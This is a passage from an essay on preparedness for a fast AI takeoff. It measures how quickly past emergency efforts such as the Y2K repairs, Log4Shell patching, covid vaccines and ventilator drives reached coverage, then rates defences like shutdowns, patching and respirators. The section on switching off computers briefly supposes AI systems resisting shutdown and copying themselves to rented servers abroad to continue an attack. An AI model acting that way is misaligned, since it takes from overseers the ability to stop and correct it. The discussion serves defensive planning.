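Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. The shortcut worked as long as every date fell in the same century. In 1999 a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64, but a year later it would get 00 − 35 = −35. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) explains that computers that read 2000 as 1900 could corrupt their data or crash. A program that got through 1 January could still fail on 29 February, because 2000 was a leap year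 and 1900 was not.

The fault spread to millions of programs because programmers reused the shortcut for decades, and new software had to match the files of older software. It was also in the chips inside security systems, heating controls and medical equipment. According to OMB's *8th Quarterly Report* (1999), these chips were hard to trace because chip makers did not closely track how their chips were programmed and used, equipment makers often did not know whether the chips they had bought were faulty, and chips were difficult to test inside working equipment. Owners later had much the same trouble finding Log4j.

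Engineers could expand the year to four digits, or keep two and change the program to treat low numbers as years in the 2000s. Systems that exchanged data had to use the same format, or the repair could cause a failure. At the Oak Ridge nuclear site, part of a system that tracks nuclear material began using four-digit years after the rollover, while the software that transferred its files still used two. Staff carried the data on magnetic tape until they fixed the mismatch.

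### Two years or ten

The repair took anywhere from under two years to more than ten, depending on the starting date:

| Counting from | To half of the repaired federal systems in service, November 1998 | To the deadline, 1 January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| First repairs at the Social Security Administration, 1989 | 9 to 10 years | 10 to 11 years |
| First meeting of a federal working group, November 1995 | About 36 months | About 50 months |
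| GAO's warning and OMB's strategy, February 1997 | 21 months | 35 months |
| President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, February 1998 | 9 months | 23 months |

Systems that handle dates years ahead ran into the fault early. The Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, usually gets credit for starting first, in 1989, though that date is less well documented than the later ones. Some private companies with long-dated contracts also began before the government did.

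February 1997 is the best decision date for the federal effort as a whole. That month GAO, the congressional audit agency, added Y2K to its list of high-risk problems, and OMB sent Congress a strategy for fixing it. President Clinton created a council to coordinate agencies, states and companies a year later, so counting from then would leave out a year of organised work.

The Social Security Administration's early start gave it a large lead. In the first quarterly report, 71% of its critical systems needed no further repairs, compared with 21% across the government, according to Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997). But 13 other large agencies also reported that all their critical systems were ready by May 1999. Most agencies therefore needed less than ten years, although those that started late could use tools and methods that others had already developed.

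### From 21% to 99.9%

OMB divided the work into five overlapping phases: awareness, assessment, renovation (changing the code), validation (testing it) and implementation (putting it into service). Agencies first needed a list of their systems. John Koskinen, who chaired the president's council, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In November 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration found another 245 unassessed critical systems. It still finished most of its air traffic control work by June 1999.

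In the table, "ready" systems include those that never had the fault. The last two percentages cover only the systems that agencies chose to repair, not those they replaced or retired.

| Date | Critical systems | Ready | Repairs coded | Repairs in service | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% | – | – | $2.8 billion |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% | 12% | – | $3.8 billion |
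| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | 34% | – | $3.9 billion |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% | – | – | $4.7 billion |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | 55% | 27% | $5.0 billion |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | 71% | 37% | $5.4 billion |
| November 1998 | 6,696 | 61% | 90% | 52% | $6.4 billion |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 79% | 96% | 76% | $6.8 billion |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | 98% | 92% | $8.05 billion |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | – | – | $8.38 billion |

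The share of systems ready overstates the pace of repair. Half were ready by August 1998, 18 months after the decision, but CBS News reported that just over half of those had never had the fault. Half of the actual repairs were not in service until November, 21 months after the decision, which is slightly longer than the 18-month yardstick for a takeoff.

Agencies could also raise the percentage of their systems that were ready by shortening the list. Government Executive's *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998) attributed much of that spring's progress to agencies reclassifying systems as less important. If the list had stayed at its February length, the share ready in May 1998 would have been about 37% instead of 40%.

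Testing and installing the repairs took about six months, roughly as long as a whole takeoff on the shortest forecasts. Agencies had coded 55% of the repairs by May 1998 and had 52% in service by November. The lag between coding and service was also about six months in the next two quarters. Some of the testing caught mistakes. OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998) notes that independent checks had found faults in systems agencies had counted as ready.

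OMB originally set November 1999 as the target for putting all repairs into service, then moved it to March 1999 to allow more time for testing in real use. In November 1998 Steve Horn, the congressman who graded the agencies, gave the government a D and estimated that nearly a third of critical systems would miss the new target (Government Executive (1998)). GAO (1999) reported that 8% did. Horn had assumed that progress would continue at the same rate, but many agencies had scheduled much of their work for the last month before the target. OMB had criticised this because computer projects often run late, and 11 agencies did miss the target.

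Because the repairs were bunched together, it is hard to know how fast the agencies could have gone. They put 10% of the repairs into service in the three months to August 1998 and 24% in the three months to February 1999. With an earlier deadline they might have reached the faster rate sooner, but they would still have had to do the inventory and coding first.

### Money and staff

The government's cost estimate rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.38 billion in December 1999. The final figure covers fiscal years 1996 to 2000 and leaves out routine upgrades and the federal share of repairs to state systems. Costs rose partly because testing uncovered more work. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, which helped agencies pay to fix problems they found late. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody could audit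 them.

The Department of Agriculture also restricted most purchases of technology unrelated to Y2K, and the US Agency for International Development postponed a modernisation project to free money and staff for repairs.

Tens of thousands of federal employees worked on the problem alongside contractors, according to OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). Many understood old systems that few younger programmers knew. The government let agencies rehire retirees without the usual cut in their pay or military pensions, and offered some staff retention allowances of up to 25% of salary. Companies also developed tools that partly automated finding and repairing faulty dates, which OMB later credited with removing fears of a programmer shortage.

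### Was the work necessary?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The most serious federal failure GAO describes was at a ground station that processed data from an intelligence satellite. The Defense Department switched to backup procedures and restored the station by 3 January. Wind-shear warnings for aircraft failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have been dangerous in bad weather. Oregon paid some benefits a day late.

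Koskinen said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview that January, that the small number of failures showed the repairs had worked. Sceptics replied that there would have been few failures anyway. They pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less than the United States or Britain and also saw few failures. American small businesses were a similar case, since OMB warned two weeks before the deadline that many still had work to do. If unrepaired computers had been as dangerous as the warnings implied, these countries and businesses should have had serious trouble.

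There are good replies to the sceptics, but none answers them fully. Countries with fewer automated systems had less that could fail. Countries that spent little could also benefit from work done elsewhere, because suppliers repaired products they sold in many countries. The Senate committee on Y2K concluded in its final report that countries and companies that started late had gained enormously from other people's experience. More than 170 countries sent representatives to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in June 1999. Small failures may also have gone unreported, because a business could correct a wrong date on an invoice without telling anyone.

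The best direct evidence that the Y2K fault caused errors where people had not repaired it comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. By mid-February 2000, its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 sources. Officials traced most of them to doctors and other health providers who had not upgraded their systems. Medicare could simply return the claims, but a similar error in the system that paid pensions to millions of people would have been much harder to correct.

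The case for repairing building equipment in advance was weaker. By early 1999 the government had listed over 10,000 building products and found only about 3% faulty, and the few problems in lifts did not affect how they ran. Agencies could not have known this before checking, but the low fault rate supports the view that some warnings were exaggerated. The main payment and safety systems probably did need repair. It is unclear whether the whole effort was worth its cost, because nobody left a comparable set of critical systems unrepaired.

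### What the fixed date made possible

Because the deadline was certain, agencies could work backwards from it and decide what to leave until last. This triage cut the list of critical systems from 8,589 to 6,175, though agencies also repaired most of the others. In 1999 OMB selected 43 programmes in which a failure could directly harm people, such as food stamps, Medicare and air traffic control, and asked agencies to test each one from end to end with its outside partners.

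Agencies also knew when to have their backup plans ready. They submitted contingency plans in June 1999 and plans for the changeover weekend in October, listing who would be on duty and what staff would do if a system failed. In May, OMB had told agencies to limit other changes to their computers because a new change could undo a repair (*9th Quarterly Report*, 1999). The president's council considered moving the New Year holiday to 3 January, but decided against it because reprogramming computers for the new holiday would create more work. Its staff monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

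The fault did not change either, so engineers could set a test system's clock forward and see the failure before it happened. The housing department ranked its data connections by risk and tested the riskiest with both current and future dates. The Defense Department ran 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large tests of systems working together. It also traced how information moved through each main mission to find every system the mission depended on.

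Y2K test results stayed valid, so they were worth sharing, whereas with Log4Shell the later flaws soon made early reports of readiness out of date. In January 1998 the government wrote to more than 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment to ask whether their products were ready. Only about 1,600 had answered by May (OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998)). Many suppliers feared that customers would use statements about readiness in lawsuits, so in October Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing what they knew.

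In *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020), Koskinen wrote that Y2K had an "immutable deadline". GAO thought the methods used for Y2K, especially strong central leadership and complete inventories, would also work for computer security. OMB disagreed in part, saying that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much simpler than computer security, where the threat changes quickly. GAO accepted that Y2K was unique in this way but still recommended the same style of management for security.

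Unlike the Y2K fault, which had a known date and did not change, an adaptive opponent can attack before the tests are finished, switch to a different flaw once defenders have repaired the first, and disable the backups. Triage also becomes riskier. In December 1999 just under 3% of the government's less important systems were still waiting for repair. Leaving them until last was sensible when the only threat was a wrong date, but an intruder could search them for a way into the important ones.

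## The measured times side by side

Of the efforts in the preceding sections, only the synthetic rubber programme and the federal Y2K repairs clearly protected people before the harm arrived. Each took roughly two years to reach half coverage, but both had enough time because the country could live on stocks and rationing while it built rubber factories, and everyone knew the Y2K date years ahead. Log4Shell's first fix and GM's first ventilators appeared within about three weeks of the decision, but by then attacks or infections were already widespread.

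In the table, the times to first useful deployment and to half coverage both count from the decision.

| Effort | Recognition lag | To first useful deployment | To half coverage | Head start | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Near zero | 16 days | About 4–6 weeks (managed cloud systems); over 10 months (Java libraries) | None for the fix | No, though little known damage |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 11 days | 6 days | About 8 days (popular websites) | None for the fix | Partly |
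| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not reached after 7 months | Private use of the model | Not yet clear |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | About 2 years | 1 day | 6 days (servers with a ready-made fix); not reached after 30 days (all) | Nearly finished fix | No, though little known damage |
| GM ventilators, 2020 | 8 weeks | 22 days | About 3 months (planned) | Ventec's design | No |
| British ventilators, 2020 | 30 days | 31 days | Within about 15 weeks | Existing designs | No |
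| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | About 5 weeks | 191 days | Never | Yearly flu vaccine | Ready, but no epidemic came |
| H1N1 vaccine, 2009 | 37 days | 136 days | Never | Yearly flu vaccine | Mostly not |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | 125 days | 213 days | 338 days (US adults, one dose) | Years of mRNA and coronavirus research | Partly |
| Bundibugyo vaccine, 2026 | Under 2 weeks | None after 6 months | – | Vaccine for a related virus | No |
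| Mine-resistant vehicles, 2007 | 27 months | 5 months | 17 months | Proven designs | Partly |
| 155 mm shells, 2022 | 9 months at most | 11 months | Not reached after 44 months | Working plants | No |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942 | 19 months | 3 months | 24 months | Known chemistry, small plants | Yes, with stocks and rationing |
| Federal Y2K repairs, 1997 | 15 months | Before the decision | 21 months | Social Security's early start | Yes |

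GM's row represents both American ventilator drives because most of Ford's dates are planned, not actual. Half coverage is measured as a share of people for vaccines, a share of an order for trucks, and a monthly rate for shells and rubber. A difference of a month or two between rows therefore means little.

In five rows (Heartbleed, PHP2Shell, GM's ventilators, the armoured vehicles and rubber), people took longer to decide than to get the first units into use afterwards, so a quicker decision would have saved more time than quicker production. But reaching half coverage took longer than the decision in every row with figures for both, except Heartbleed, the armoured vehicles and the PHP servers with a ready-made fix.

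### Further efforts

The next group includes efforts famous for their speed and some that ran late. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, show how fast engineers have worked when a government gave them priority, though neither was a defence.

| Effort | Recognition lag | To first useful deployment | To half coverage | Head start | In time? |
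|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huoshenshan hospital, Wuhan, 2020 | About 3 weeks | 11–12 days | 16 days (beds in two new hospitals) | 2003 hospital design, prefabricated rooms | No |
| Explorer 1, 1958 | About 5 weeks | About 12 weeks | – | Spare test vehicles, finished satellite | No: Sputnik was already in orbit |
| Temporary cockpit bars, 2001 | 4 weeks | Within about a month | Within about a month | Simple bars and locks | Only against a repeat |
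| Permanent cockpit doors, 2002 | 4 months | Not dated | Within 15 months | Talks since October 2001 | Only against a repeat |
| Secondary cockpit barriers, 2018 law | Not dated | Deadline moved to 2026 (about 8 years) | – | None | No known attack in the meantime |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal, 2022 | 3 days | About 10 months | – | Existing port, chartered ship | Yes, for 6% of German gas use |
| New York smallpox vaccinations, 1947 | About a month | Within days | 18 days or never, depending on the count | Old vaccine, doses in stock | Outbreak probably already over |
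| US aircraft, 1940 | 28 months | Already producing | 17 months | French and British orders | Partly |
| US merchant ships, 1917 | Not dated | 4 months | Not reached by the armistice (19 months) | Ships already under construction | Partly |
| Manhattan Project, 1941 | About 2 years | Just under 4 years | – | Physics research only | The feared German bomb never came |
| Chain Home, Britain's radar stations, 1935 | Over a year | Under 2 years | Under 4 years | Known radio technology | Yes |
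| SAGE, computers directing US air defence, 1953 | About 4 years | About 5 years | Not dated | Experimental computers | Missiles soon made it less useful |
| DNS fix for the internet's address system, 2008 | About 2 months | 99 days | No reliable count | Known remedy | Yes, by 13 days |

Several of these entries depend on which date or count one accepts. Workers began building Huoshenshan on 23 January 2020 and finished on 2 February. Michigan Public (2020) reports that it opened the next day, while ENR's *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed* reports that patients arrived on 4 February. The 16-day figure rests on the generous assumption that every bed in both hospitals was ready when the second one opened. Covid-19 cases had already passed 20,000, according to KFF Health News' *In Round-The-Clock Effort, China Succeeds In Building Hospital In 10 Days*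 (2020), and officials were converting other buildings into hospitals.

JPL, the laboratory that built Explorer 1, gives two incompatible dates for the order to build it. JPL's *Explorer 1* (2018) puts the order after a rival Navy rocket exploded on 6 December 1957, and the satellite on the launch pad 84 days after the order. But the launch on 31 January 1958 came only 56 days after the explosion. JPL's *Space Pioneers Recall First US Satellite Launch Upon 40th Anniversary* dates the order to November, which fits the 84-day figure.

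The New York figures differ by much more. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) reports that over 6 million of the city's 7.8 million people were vaccinated. Sepkowitz (2004), in *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited*, added up the daily counts in *The New York Times* and got about 2.5 million. On one day the announced total rose from 3.45 million to 4.4 million, although clinics had vaccinated only 200,000 more people. If the first figure is right, the city vaccinated more than half its population within 18 days, but if the second is right, it never reached half. Vaccine supplies ran out on 16 April, and by then health workers had probably stopped the outbreak by vaccinating the patients' contacts.

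The Wilhelmshaven lag runs from Russia's invasion of Ukraine to 27 February 2022, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz approved the project, according to DW's *Germany* (2022). Counting from earlier warnings about Russian gas would make the lag far longer. The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022) reports that German officials were still recommending more Russian gas in October 2021.

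For aircraft, half coverage means building 25,000 planes a year, half of what President Roosevelt asked for on 16 May 1940. According to monthly records in ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, factories passed that rate in October 1941 and the full rate in August 1942. Almost half of the planes built in October 1941 were trainers, and only 42 were heavy bombers.

Dates for the last four rows are more approximate because each effort had more than one plausible decision date. The count for the Manhattan Project starts in October 1941, when Roosevelt approved a large atomic programme, but he did not authorise the full set of factories until late 1942. The DNS count starts at the end of March 2008, when software makers met secretly. They released their fixes together on 8 July, and details of the flaw leaked 13 days later.

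### What the times depend on

Nearly all the quick deployments began with something already built. JPL had made twelve test vehicles for an earlier missile programme, and nine were left over when Sputnik flew, according to Inverse. Its engineers had also quietly built a satellite after the Army's own project lost out to the Navy's. NASA Earth Observatory quotes JPL historians who call the story of a satellite built in under 90 days a "legend". At Wilhelmshaven, a chartered ship turned the liquid gas back into vapour, so the builders needed only a jetty and a 26-kilometre pipeline. Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* adds that the government granted exceptional permits and did without environmental impact assessments.

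Shell production does not fit this pattern. The US Army started with working plants and a long-established product, but it is still far short of its target because those plants could supply only part of the increase.

**Some projects reused a proven design.** The builders of Huoshenshan copied a temporary hospital that Beijing had put up for SARS in 2003, according to CSIS's *Coronavirus Update Rapid Construction of Medical Facilities* (2020). The armoured vehicles used a decades-old hull shape. Repeating one design also makes each copy quicker to build. According to Cancian and colleagues, American yards took 105 days to build a standard Liberty cargo ship in July 1942 and about 40 by the end of the war. SAGE's engineers, by contrast, had to invent much of the computing as they went, and the first centre took about five years.

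The Manhattan Project is the exception. Its scientists invented two kinds of bomb and the factories to fuel them in just under four years, about as long as the Army has so far spent trying to make more of an existing type of shell. The project had the highest national priority and built competing types of plant side by side, before anyone knew which would work. A government can therefore shorten the time invention takes, but few defences are likely to get that treatment.

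The Log4Shell fix was slowest to reach Java libraries that had to wait for a chain of other independent developers, and the PHP2Shell fix was slowest on servers that each customer had to update independently.

The number of parties seems to matter mostly when each one is free to delay. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had to get hundreds of carriers, about 500 of them foreign, to reinforce their cockpit doors. Yet more than 10,000 aircraft had reinforced doors by the deadline of 9 April 2003, according to Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline*. The FAA could stop an aircraft from flying, but nobody had similar power over the owners of neglected web servers. Some airlines did get more time, though. Aviation Week's *Cockpit Door Deadline Passes, But Not Without Minor Extension* reports that they had until 31 July to get certain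 combinations of door and aircraft certified.

**Specialised plant.** Rubber needed new chemical works and shells need new forges, and both took years. American aircraft output reached half of its target rate in 17 months, about as long as it took to get half of the armoured trucks into the field. It rose that quickly partly because of the mix of planes, since output of trainers reached half of its eventual peak after 17 months but output of heavy bombers took 38. French and British purchases from 1938 had also paid for larger factories, though Cancian and colleagues note that only 4 of the 19 main wartime models existed by mid-1940.

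The secondary cockpit barrier is a better exception. It is a simple gate that blocks the way whenever the cockpit door opens in flight. It needs no special factory, though no attack was forcing the pace of its deployment. Congress required it in 2018, and FAA (2023) issued the final rule five years later. AVweb's *FAA Delays Secondary Cockpit Barrier Mandate* reports that airlines then won another year because no manufacturer had a certified design and the manuals and training were not ready.

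**Tests that take time.** The two cockpit door upgrades are close to a controlled comparison because they involved the same regulator and largely the same aircraft. In October 2001 the FAA let airlines fit steel bars and locks without the usual proof that the door would behave safely if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Major airlines fitted them to 4,000 planes in 32 days, according to FreightWaves. Permanent doors had to stop intruders and bullets and still pass the pressure test. Walker reported in *Flight International* that the FAA had found it hard to reconcile the security and pressure requirements, and Boeing (2003) described the work as an 18-month effort. Most of the delay came from design and testing, since the FAA approved many designs within hours of receiving the final documents. The covid-19 vaccines also spent most of their development time in testing, in their case human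 trials.

The 2009 flu vaccine needed no efficacy trial, but most of it still arrived late because production was slow. Removing the longest test saves only as much time as the next slowest step allows.

A proven design usually comes with factories, trained staff and old test results, so most rows that score well on one factor score well on several, and a couple of dozen cases are too few to separate the factors' effects. Still, every physical defence here that reached its first users within about a month of the decision used or adapted something that already existed.

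### Fast projects are easier to remember

Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison keeps an online list, "Fast", of ambitious projects that people finished quickly, such as the Empire State Building in 410 days. A project that ran late could appear on it only as a contrast. The efforts compared here have a milder version of this selection bias, because people wrote about most of them for being unusual.

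Much of the evidence also comes from participants describing their own success, including Boeing, JPL and the companies at Wilhelmshaven. OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), a press release from three of the firms involved, calls ten months "record time", and its dates appear sound. But *Breakneck LNG Build-Out Shows Germany Can Move Fast* (Rinke and Kranz, 2022) points out that Berlin's new airport opened a decade late, so an estimate of German building times based on Wilhelmshaven alone would be badly wrong.

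The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected a large database of projects that, unlike the cases here, includes forgettable ones. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects finished on time and within budget. Crash efforts, at least the remembered ones, have done better on time. Roughly half of those here that had a target date met it. Explorer 1, GM's ventilators and the permanent cockpit doors were on time, while Ford's ventilators, the British ventilator targets, the 2009 vaccine forecast and the shells were not. The United States also missed its July 1917 target of 22,000 aircraft within 12 months. Industry had produced 11,754 by the armistice, 16 months after the target was set.

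The two rates are not directly comparable. Flyvbjerg's projects had to meet a budget as well as a deadline, while governments in an emergency often set budget limits aside. His measure also compares each project with its own plan, so it doesn't show which projects were quick. Ford's ventilators, for example, were quick by normal standards but still missed their deadline. Crash efforts may do better than ordinary projects because they get priority and money, or because the failures are forgotten. We can't tell from these cases how much each explanation contributes.

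There is some bias in the other direction, because spectacular failures such as the Mesquite shell plant also attract auditors and reporters. The efforts most likely to be missing are those that officials quietly cancelled or that never got beyond a plan. Including them would add rows with no first deployment, so a new defence would probably take longer than the times measured here.

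## Which defences could be ready in time

A three-month takeoff leaves time to switch systems off, patch well-maintained computers and hand out equipment that is already in storage. Eighteen months may also be enough to produce a vaccine or convert a factory. Building large power transformers or new heavy industry takes longer.

The verdicts in the table are about whether each defence could reach half coverage in time, counting from the decision date. They assume that officials decide on the first day of the takeoff and that defenders work as fast as in the closest past effort, with no speedup from AI. "Likely" means the past effort reached half coverage well within the time, and "possible" means it did so close to the limit or only in good conditions.

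| Defence | Closest case | 3 months | 18 months | 60 months | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting systems, shutting down known computing sites | US agencies and Log4Shell | Likely, with a plan ready | Likely | Likely, if people can still do without the systems | Copies on unlisted machines |
| Patching one urgent flaw | Log4Shell, PHP2Shell | Likely on managed systems | Likely | Likely | Old or forgotten machines, for years |
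| Patching thousands of flaws | Project Glasswing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Software nobody maintains |
| Rewriting critical software | Y2K | Unlikely | A few chosen systems | Possible | Most other software |
| Emergency rules | CISA directives | Likely | Likely | Likely | Anyone outside the government's authority |
| Emergency specialist staff | Current US hiring times | Unlikely without a reserve | Likely | Likely | People who cannot get a clearance |
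| Protective equipment from stock | Smallpox doses in 1947 | Likely, if the stock exists | Likely | Likely | People the stock does not cover |
| Protective equipment from new lines | Ventilators | Possible | Likely | Likely | Most of the public |
| Vaccines | Covid-19 | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | People who refuse or cannot get a dose |
| Indoor air disinfection | Current lamp output, cockpit doors | Unlikely | Some vital workplaces | Possible | Homes and small businesses |
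| Spare large transformers | Current waiting times | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Sites with unusual designs |
| New factory output | Armoured vehicles, rubber, shells | Unlikely | Only with proven designs and ordinary factories | Possible | Depends on the slowest input |

### Switching off and repairing computers

Operators can disconnect a machine in minutes, but settling who may give the order and finding every machine it covers takes longer. CISA gave agencies six days to find and deal with systems affected by the Log4Shell vulnerability. A government that already had the legal power, a list of sites and a rehearsed procedure could probably halt the known AI data centres well within three months, unless the AI systems resisted.

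Sienicki and Sienicki list distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. If an AI had copied itself to rented servers abroad, those copies would be among the last to be shut down, and one surviving copy might be enough to continue an attack. Dependence would get worse in a long takeoff, because hospitals and power companies could come to rely on the systems that officials wanted to shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people do not lose control just by delegating work to AI, as long as they keep the right to decide and can replace the system. This defence therefore includes keeping a working replacement, which operators have to pay for in advance.

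Patching works within a short takeoff when there is one urgent flaw and a fix is ready. Half of the supported PHP servers were safe within six days of the decision to release the fix. Project Glasswing is a better guide to what happens if AI finds thousands of flaws at once. Its open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had, which fits a 60-month takeoff only if new reports stop arriving. In both cases, some systems stay unpatched for years.

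Rewriting a program in a safer form, for instance in a programming language that prevents common memory errors, would remove many flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching can't do. The closest measured case is Y2K, where engineers changed only how programs handled dates and still needed 21 months to get half of the federal repairs into service. Testing and installation took about six of those months. A rewrite changes far more code and would need at least as much testing, so an 18-month takeoff would leave no more than a year for choosing the systems and writing the new versions. That might be enough for a short list of programs, such as the ones that control a power grid.

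### Staff and emergency rules

Officials can write a rule quickly. CISA issued its three-day patching rule eight days after the president asked for it, although agencies then had 180 days to comply fully.

Recruiting people to carry out an emergency plan takes longer. The Institute for Law & AI, which studied how the US government could bring in AI security experts during a crisis, found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. A three-month takeoff could therefore end before the first recruits started work.

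Each hiring route also limits whom the government can bring in or what work they can do. One lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost, but not from companies, where most of the leading AI experts work. Another allows company staff but bars them from work that regular employees do. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, which creates conflicts of interest, or cannot get a security clearance because they are not American citizens.

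The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who have already passed their checks and trained together, like military reservists. Agencies could also sign contracts in advance that keep experts on call. Either measure would get the slow work done before the decision date, as Moderna's earlier research did for its vaccine.

More staff would not remove every delay. Forethought notes that the FDA's advisers met to consider Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The FDA must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the wait. Legislators can shorten a notice period in advance, but people still need time to read the evidence and argue about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during the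 technological change of 1925 to 2025. Officials would be in roughly that position if ten years of change happened in one.

### Protective equipment

Masks and respirators work against any germ that people breathe in, so defenders can buy them before the germ is identified, but the US stockpile would not last long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the national stockpile in 2022 at about 540 million disposable N95 respirators, which would last about 50 million essential workers about 11 days at one each per day. An abstract from AMSUS, an association of federal health professionals, estimates that American health care could need 7.41 billion respirators over six months if staff changed them between patients. That is about 41 million a day, so the same stock would last about 13 days.

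New production would start late and face competition. In an emergency, the whole world depends on the same limited foreign supply chains for masks, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The ventilator drives suggest that a converted factory could make its first respirators in about a month, and half of a large order within three months. But a government could not count on getting filters and other parts as easily as GM found suppliers in 2020, because every other country would be ordering them too.

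One elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters, can take the place of hundreds of disposable masks. According to *The Four Pillars*, an essay on biological defence, a typical model lets through less than 1% of particles, works for six months without new filters and can be stored for more than ten years. If everyone wore one that also filtered the air they breathed out, transmission would fall by a factor of about 10,000, because air would pass through two filters between one person and the next.

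The essay estimates that between 12 and 45 million American workers are needed to keep infrastructure running. It proposes that the United States stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million, so that most critical workers could have one within 24 hours. That budget allows less than $17 per respirator, but the essay gives a price range of $20 to $80. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5. The budget is feasible only if those products pass the necessary tests or a large order brings prices down.

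Stockpiles matter most in the first weeks of an outbreak. *The Four Pillars* assumes that infections double every three days, which would take them from 0.1% of the population to nearly everyone in about 30 days. A converted factory needs roughly that long to make its first deliveries. There would be 30 days to respond only if someone detected the germ by the time it had infected 0.1% of people, which is hard if it spreads for a long time before causing symptoms.

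*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion and recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for the vital workforce. It assumed a near-best-case response, with quick officials and a public that largely complied, so its finding that such defences are plausible is about the equipment, not whether people would respond that well. Respirators might also be inadequate against a germ that persists in soil and dust. People would then need sealed shelters with filtered air as well, and the study proposes building prototypes because basic questions about these shelters are still open.

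### Vaccines and clean air

A vaccine could reach half of a population within an 18-month takeoff only if scientists had already studied a related germ. Covid-19 vaccines took 11 months from the decision and 15 from the sequence to reach that share, and an engineered germ's sequence might not be available until late in the takeoff. Any earlier preparation would have to work against many possible germs, but American policy has favoured what *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* calls "one bug, one drug", which means developing a new product for each new threat, often over years and for billions of dollars.

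Cleaner indoor air would work against many airborne germs at once. Three methods are at very different stages.

**Filters.** Portable air cleaners could be put to use soonest because they are already on sale. Patel and colleagues suggest supplying vital workplaces with enough of them for 2.5 "equivalent air changes" an hour, which would remove germs as fast as replacing all the air in the room 2.5 times an hour. Nobody has timed a mass installation of air cleaners. The ventilator drives are the nearest guide to how fast manufacturers could make more air cleaners.

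**Far-ultraviolet lamps** emit light at wavelengths of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which kills germs but barely penetrates skin. One $500 lamp could provide about 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour in a room of 30 square metres, more than four times the RAND target, according to a calculation in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*. The calculation comes from a computer model of one small room, and larger workplaces would need more lamps.

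The supply of far-UVC lamps is small. Götting and Belenky (2024), in *Solid-State Far-UVC Emission*, reported that manufacturers did not yet produce the lamps at scale, that fixtures cost $500 to $2,000, and that the cost would probably not fall below about $100. The manufacturer Excimerlight has since claimed to make 10,000 to 30,000 units a month. An order for one million, or one for every 50 essential workers, would take all of that output for 33 to 100 months. Other companies also make lamps, but they would have other customers too.

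Manufacturers' claims need caution. Far UV Technologies (2020) said that it was making several thousand units a month and expected to make over a million in 2021. It probably didn't come close, because Götting and Belenky found an industry without large-scale production three years later. Excimerlight also advertises a lamp without a filter, although Götting and Belenky say that existing lamps need one to block other wavelengths that can harm skin and eyes. A cheaper technology could help in a long takeoff, but Compound Semiconductor's *PureFize presents alternative Far UVC technology* (2026) describes one candidate whose light source had only been shown to be feasible.

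A lack of large trials also delays the use of far-UVC lamps. Hospitals and schools want these trials before they install the lamps, but no manufacturer wants to pay for trials that would benefit its rivals equally, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. A government could fund the trials now for much less than the lamps would cost.

**Glycol vapour.** Triethylene glycol is used in fog machines and natural gas processing, and its vapour seems to kill airborne germs. *The Four Pillars* estimates that the United States already makes enough each year to continuously treat all of its industrial floorspace and a fraction of its homes. Production would therefore be a much smaller obstacle than it is for lamps.

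There is not yet enough evidence to settle the main questions about the safety and effectiveness of glycol vapors. BlueDot Impact's *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission* estimates that a focused team could settle them within 18 to 24 months for a few million dollars. Even if the work began on the first day of an 18-month takeoff, it would at best finish just as the takeoff ended.

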